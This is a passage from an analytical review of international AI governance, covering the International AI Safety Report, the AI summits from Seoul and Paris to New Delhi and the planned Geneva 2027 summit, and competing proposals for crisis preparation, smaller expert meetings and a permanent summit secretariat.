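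That proposal became Bengio's "State of the Science" report, later renamed the International AI Safety Report. Under the UK government's plan, academics would write it with advice from a panel of national representatives. An interim version appeared in May 2024. Bengio worked with about 100 experts on the first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the advisory panel had representatives from 30 countries, the UN and the European Union.

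The report's method is similar to the IPCC's. The experts review existing research, set out where scientists agree and disagree, and leave policy to governments. But the IPCC is a permanent body with 195 member governments, whose delegates approve its main summaries line by line. Bengio's report began as a commission from one government, and its advisory panel covers far fewer countries. This made the report faster to produce, which matters because critics fault the IPCC for slowness and AI changes much more quickly than the climate. However, most governments had no part in the report, so they have less reason to treat its findings as their own.

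Cuéllar had hoped that the expert panel would lead to a permanent organisation. The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose standing is closer to the IPCC's. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN is fast or technically capable enough to keep up with AI, and they note that it generally cannot override sovereign states. They use Bengio's report as a working reference and take from it their division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

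## Later summits and the case for smaller meetings

### From Seoul to Geneva

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. They added innovation and inclusivity to the original subject of safety, which some critics thought diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds some merit in that complaint. It also notes that attendance fell, which it considers natural for an event billed as a "mini summit", and credits the summit with at least two substantive outcomes. In Seoul, AI companies announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing the risks of their most advanced models.

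The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger. According to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, the organisers invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, including artists. Safety became part of one of five themes, and the other four were the future of work, innovation, global governance and AI in the public interest. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* says President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to present a "third way" between American and Chinese leadership. The closing statement on AI safety and inclusion was non-binding, but the United States refused to sign it, and the UK, which had started the series, did the same, according to The Geopolitics.

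India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the Global South. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* counts delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* gives more than 250,000 registrations, while *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) cites 600,000 participants. Either figure is more than a thousand times the attendance at Bletchley, though New Delhi also had a public expo.

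The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading AI and its benefits. It calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust". Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, however, notes that the declaration relies on non-binding wording and finds that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

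Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will direct the preparations, which include open consultations called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

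### The proposal to start small

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), an expert comment by an unknown author, came out on the third day of the New Delhi summit. The author predicted that New Delhi would not produce a meaningful agreement on international governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". Since 2023 the series had taken in more countries, companies and organisations, and safety now competed for attention with promises to spread AI faster. India also wanted to attract business, show off models trained on Indian data, and present itself as an alternative to the US and China as a technology partner. These national aims are good reasons to hold a very large event, but they do little to help delegates negotiate.

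The author's proposed remedy is "splintering to scale", in which experts or regional groups would develop a solution in a small meeting, test it and build support for it before taking it to a large gathering. Examples include a scientific conference on safe AI that Chinese researchers attend, work on technical standards, and efforts by civil society to agree on "red lines", meaning risks that nobody should accept, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. States with a reputation for building consensus could then champion the results. The author suggested three, including Switzerland, which announced the next day that it would host the next big summit.

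Crowding explains only part of the problem. Bletchley was small and had a narrow agenda, but the governments there agreed only on a non-binding statement. Smaller meetings also would not stop the US and China from competing for an advantage in AI, and the comment's author accepts that a global agreement is a "non-starter" without them.

The proposal is more convincing for technical work. Scientists can agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge while their governments still disagree about restricting it, and regulators can adopt the resulting standard one at a time. But a red line has little force until governments accept it and allow some way to check their compliance. The author does not explain how a small meeting could persuade them to do so.

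The author ends the comment by warning that a global AI crisis may arrive before effective governance does, and by urging supporters of governance to prepare for such a crisis. Wilkinson and three colleagues developed the same idea at length a month later.

### Why Wilkinson and her colleagues expect a deadlock

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on binding international rules may be possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They drew on published research and 2025 interviews with crisis experts. The paper does not show which of its four authors wrote which part.

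They begin with the barriers to agreement. The US is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Both governments also hope that much more capable AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries worry about being cut off from the technology, so they are less keen on strict rules.

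International institutions are too weak to overcome this rivalry. The UN works by consensus, which tends to reduce an agreement to what the least willing member will accept. The US has withdrawn from several international bodies. The EU has passed a detailed AI law, but few other governments have copied it.

Private companies also have far more money and information than the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026 and compare this with the €1 billion the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act.

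The last barrier is disagreement about facts. Public trust in governments, media and science has fallen in many democracies, and governments can hardly agree to limit a danger unless they accept that it exists.

The authors conclude that "better-designed summits" cannot solve the problem, though they accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. Their argument is strongest on the US and China, since neither country's reasons for refusing have much to do with summit design. In July 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggested that the two countries were moving further apart.

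### How a crisis could lead to agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues borrow the term "focusing event" from political science to describe a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and attracts sustained attention. It can expose hidden risks and make leaders more afraid of doing nothing than of acting. It also temporarily weakens the people who would normally block a change. The opportunity for change ends when attention moves on and the old interests recover.

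According to the paper, whether governments use the opportunity depends on four things. People must understand the event as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure. Someone with recognised authority must be able to act quickly. Laws, forums or emergency procedures for responding must already exist. Enough of the main players must benefit from the reforms to keep them in place.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 fits this account best. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to intervene. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, governments created the Financial Stability Board out of an existing body, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital. Regulators also began to score the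 largest banks, and those that score above a set threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. But poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the new rules.

WannaCry, a malicious program that locked people's files and demanded payment, caused a more limited crisis. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain. The new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the British response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. The attack led to little new international governance, and the paper attributes this to the lack of any institution with the power to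 act.

The paper cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning. The pandemic officially killed more than 7 million people, and probably many more, yet it led to few lasting international mechanisms. Governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The paper notes that even the Pandemic Agreement that followed has only non-binding guidance, or none, on critical matters such as fair access to vaccines.

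They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if its cause is clear and it harms the major powers equally. Trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate in the affected field also help. A crisis in finance or critical infrastructure is therefore more likely to produce such rules than a disaster with a disputed cause.

### What they recommend

Much of the advice is about preparing agreements and institutions in advance. Governments should draft treaties in separate parts, so that negotiators can pick those that fit a particular crisis. The model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The US had led work on a full draft years before other countries were ready to accept it, so agreement came relatively quickly once they were. Wilkinson and colleagues also want emergency channels between leaders, like the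 Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and continued contact between scientists from rival countries.

They would give the AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to emergencies, in addition to their research. The institutes' international network could host teams of experts who diagnose a failure and advise several governments at once. At home, governments should define the conditions that trigger emergency powers, such as demanding data from companies or temporarily restricting a system. Courts and transparency rules would limit the use of these powers.

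The paper also recommends that developers use "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output, such as the missing step in a plan for a chemical attack. A "kill switch" shuts down or pauses the whole system. Either could work well for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but they would be much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a user could run a copy without the safeguard. This limitation matters because many of the crises in the paper begin with deliberate misuse.

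The advice to companies is closest to Wilkinson's doctoral research on how companies act together. Under it, competing AI developers would agree in advance on what each should do in an emergency. Precedents include a 2018 agreement among technology companies on cybersecurity and a 2024 one on the use of AI around elections. The authors admit that conditions for such a deal are poor, and suggest presenting it as an apolitical effort to gather evidence and keep markets stable.

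To avoid repeating the unfairness that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the paper also proposes that international bodies help poorer countries prepare and that regional centres share monitoring and forensic equipment. Otherwise, countries with no part in the preparations would probably have to accept rules that others had written, as they did after the crisis.

### Do past crises support the argument?

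The paper's historical cases are good evidence that a crisis can speed up an agreement, but weaker evidence that AI governance needs a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three main cases to show different kinds of response and do not compare them systematically with agreements reached in calmer times. Some of their own examples suggest that a crisis is not necessary. They mention no disaster behind the Kigali Amendment, only a change in political alignment. The UN norms on cyberspace that WannaCry helped to clarify date back to 2015, two years before the attack.

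The record of success is also mixed. Of the three main cases, only the financial crisis led to major international reforms. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is another strong example, because governments afterwards agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. But the authors discuss it only briefly, and governments already had a place to negotiate, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

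The biggest difficulty is that managing a crisis well requires capable institutions and agreement about what happened, while the paper describes a deadlock in which institutions are weak and governments cannot agree on basic facts. A crisis might change leaders' priorities overnight, but it cannot create a trusted investigator or a tested procedure that quickly. The response to an AI crisis tomorrow could therefore easily resemble the response to COVID-19.

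The type of crisis would matter a great deal. If automated trading systems froze markets in New York, London and Shanghai at once, central banks would have a common problem and established ways to work on it. If someone used AI to engineer a pathogen, governments would probably argue about its origin again. A loss of control over an AI system could be even harder to investigate, because the developer would hold most of the evidence and a rival state might suspect a deliberate attack.

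The ready-made treaty raises a related problem. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle before a crisis its main obligations and, in general terms, how to manage compliance, but the deadlock is a refusal to accept such obligations. They answer that governments can agree on a draft without adopting it, and leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty for later. That would save time on the wording but not much on verification, which is where they think China's objection lies.

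The paper is fairly open about these limits. It warns that AI could follow climate change, where repeated shocks have not led to adequate commitments, and calls its own approach "explicitly second-best". Most of the preparations would also be worth making if no crisis came, because independent testing and emergency contacts are useful in smaller incidents, and this is a better reason to adopt them than the historical claim.

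### Can the large summits be repaired?

Other researchers think the summits deserve more investment. In January 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* credited the series with the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' commitments and Bengio's scientific report. It recommended moving from "an improvised sequence of summits" to a more formal structure, with attention to who hosts, who attends, who sets the agenda and how often the meetings take place. Representatives of earlier hosts took part in a workshop for the project, which gave the researchers good information about how the summits worked but also some closeness to the people who ran them.

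In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, including Bengio, published an update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They found that the series had grown but still relied on informal rules, agendas set by each host and a temporary secretariat. They want a lasting secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. They also propose two tracks of participation, so that public involvement can grow without displacing sustained work on frontier AI.

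This plan directly addresses the complaint about crowding by keeping the big event but protecting a space for specialists. A permanent staff could also carry work over from one host to the next. *Do AI summits work?* probably supports the case for technical meetings, but it argues that the real work should begin outside the summits, with the large gatherings serving mainly to spread the results.

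Critics from civil society are more concerned with power. Alanoca and Okolo report complaints that companies had captured the New Delhi summit and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. They want the Geneva summit to put cooperation among all affected groups ahead of corporate interests. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* welcomes much of the New Delhi declaration but criticises it for not addressing human rights and having no mechanism to track voluntary commitments. A secretariat could track these commitments, but it would not by itself give a union or a rights group any influence over the agenda.

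In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. This is modest and useful, since a government that ignores a promise currently faces little scrutiny at the next meeting. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in the Deccan Herald, argues that Switzerland's experience of direct democracy could help it give the public a voice, but only if planning starts early. Switzerland's open consultations are a chance to do this, although the hosts are not obliged to act on what they hear.

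The Oxford authors and Wilkinson's group disagree partly because they expect different things from a summit. The Oxford authors praise the summits for voluntary commitments and shared science, and a better-run series could plausibly produce more of both without waiting for a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues want binding rules that constrain the most powerful states and companies, and no secretariat can make Washington or Beijing accept those.

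The two plans still fit together fairly well. A lasting secretariat with regular technical meetings is the kind of institution that Wilkinson and colleagues want in place before a crisis. If they are right about the deadlock, the Oxford reforms would not end it but would leave governments better prepared for an emergency.

### Too exclusive in 2023, too crowded in 2026

In the 2023 comment on gender, Swali objected to the exclusivity of the Bletchley summit. In 2026, *Do AI summits work?* criticised the series for admitting too many people and subjects. Both complaints can be true, because attending a summit is different from having influence there. The New Delhi summit attracted hundreds of thousands of people, but its main day was for technology executives and state representatives. The 2026 comment itself mentions concerns that the summit sidelined civil society, some of whose members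 went to fringe events instead.

The remedies conflict more. Swali wanted more kinds of people to shape the discussion, but a small expert meeting has to leave most people out. The 2026 comment asks for "global, diverse inputs" and warns against repeating existing inequalities of power, but does not say who would choose the participants. If governments and companies chose them, the meetings could easily have the same faults that critics found at Bletchley. A small meeting with places reserved for unions, campaigners and researchers from poorer countries would satisfy both complaints better than another vast expo.

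Chatham House's comments differ more clearly on the agenda. *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (May 2024) welcomed the chance to move beyond a "narrow but important focus on safety" and discuss how poorer countries could develop AI themselves. India later made that subject central, and the 2026 comment listed competition between safety and other subjects among the reasons to expect little progress on governance.

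None of this shows that anyone changed their mind, because no known author wrote more than one of the three comments.
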